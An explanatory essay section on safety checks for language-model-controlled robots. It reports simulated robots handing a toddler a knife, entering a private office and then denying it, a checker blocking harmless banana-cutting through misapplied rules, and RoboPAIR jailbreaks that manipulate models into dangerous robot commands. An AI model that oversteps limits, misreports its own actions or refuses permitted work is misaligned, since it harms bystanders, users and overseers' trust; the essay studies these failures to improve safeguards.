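Twenty of those 22 refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, each model attempted each task 20 times, so this model refused that task every time. The other 280 trials included two refusals. The 7% is therefore a poor guide to any of the models, which seem to have refused a given task either consistently or hardly ever.

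Counting only explicit refusals is a strict measure, because an arm that fumbles the task or stops halfway has not refused. An action model that produces only movements may also have no way to refuse explicitly. Even so, recognition rates in writing were near 90%, and these arms refused far less often. Popular AI concludes that the machine needs limits of its own, because a model's willingness to refuse is a weak barrier.

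### Knowing the rule and handing over the knife

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested the same models in both ways. They gave five recent Claude models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then as tasks for a simulated robot that the model controlled. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. As robots they often did not:

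- Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.
- Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and then denied it in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in.

The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so these results don't estimate how often a robot would do such things in a home. Comparing the written and simulated versions is more informative. The models often misunderstood their simulated surroundings, whereas the written versions described the surroundings to them. For example, a sentence that mentions a toddler and a knife gives a model most of the information it would otherwise have to perceive.

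The knife case required Haiku to identify what it was holding and who was in front of it, and then predict what its next movement would lead to. A better constitution, with another rule against giving knives to small children, would not help much with this. Winfield's consequence engine, which simulated movements instead of judging a description of them, was made for the prediction step.

The denials are a different problem, because a language model's account of what it did, unlike DIARC's execution trace, can sound plausible and still be false. Anyone checking whether the robot entered the office should therefore have a log that the model cannot write to.

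### When the checker sees what the planner sees

A second language model might catch the first one's mistakes. Sermanet and colleagues tested this with seven driving scenes from RoboPAIR, an earlier project in which researchers manipulated language models into giving robots dangerous commands. They assumed that the manipulation had already succeeded and gave the second model the resulting command and pictures of the road.

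Without a constitution or any special prompting, the checker judged five of the seven commands correctly. It got all seven right when the prompt asked it to reason step by step and warned it about claims that the scene was imaginary. With some constitutions, it got all seven right without the extra prompting. But all seven commands were dangerous, so a checker that rejected everything would also have had a perfect score. The test therefore gives little evidence of how many good commands such a checker would block.

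The planner and the checker may also make the same mistakes. Suppose a planner proposes something harmful in one plan out of 100, and a checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the planner's misses one harmful plan in 10. Then one plan in 1,000 is both harmful and approved. If the checker instead misreads every scene that the planner misreads, one plan in 100 is harmful and approved, as if there were no checker. The rate is likely to be somewhere between these two for models that use the same camera and similar training data.

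Sermanet and colleagues reply that a separate checker is harder to attack, because its prompt is fixed and marks where the text under examination begins and ends. They propose a guarded "safety brain" between the planner and the robot's body, much like Arkin's governor between controller and actuators, but they did not build the complete system. RoboGuard goes further and withholds the user's words from the model that interprets the rules. Both measures help against manipulation, but neither corrects a mistake that the planner and checker both make about what is in the picture. To catch that, the checker would need different sensors or at least a differently trained model.

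### A second is a long time for a robot

Jindal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the last moment in a video at which somebody could still have prevented an injury. Its average error was three quarters of a second, long enough for a person walking toward a robot to cover about a metre. Its answer was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. These errors were measured on recorded clips and do not include the time the model took to answer.

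Making the check more accurate tends to make it slower. The 297,982-character constitution takes longer to process than a short one, and step-by-step reasoning adds more delay. Jindal and colleagues found that every model they tested became safer with more time to reason, and that the small, fast models suited to running on a robot were generally less accurate.

A shorter constitution can help reduce the delay. One with 32 rules and 12,545 characters had an average agreement of 82.3%, only two points below the best. The check can also run once for each step of a plan instead of once for each motor command, since a robot that is about to fetch a knife can wait a second. Faster dangers, such as an elbow swinging toward somebody's face, are better left to force limits and collision sensors that don't use language. This division can miss movements that become wrong halfway through, such as when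 a child runs into the kitchen after the checker has approved fetching the knife.

### The banana and the egg

Sermanet and colleagues also tried a constitution in a live video call. A participant pointed a camera at a table and asked the model whether to use the tool on the left on whatever was on the board. The model estimated a 0% chance of a violation when the tool was a knife and the board held a banana. When the board held a hand instead, it estimated 92% and cited a rule against harming living things.

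On another occasion it prohibited cutting the banana because a different rule protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. The researchers consider the banana decision a failure of common sense, but not the egg decision, because some people think it is wrong to use animals for food.

The two cases need different remedies. Somebody who wants a robot to cook eggs can change the rule, while a vegan household can keep it. The main advantage of a constitution is that people can edit its norms in plain language. The banana case is harder to fix because the rule about fragile items is sound and the model had allowed the same fruit before. Adding an exception for bananas would not solve the problem with tomatoes.

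RoboGuard's formulas avoid some of this, since the logic program always gives the same verdict on the same plan. But the language model writes new formulas for each scene, and these could protect the banana in one kitchen but not in the next. An engineer can at least read the formula and find the mistake before the robot moves. With a constitution, the engineer sees the model's interpretation only when it gives a verdict, and the reason it states may not be what produced that verdict.
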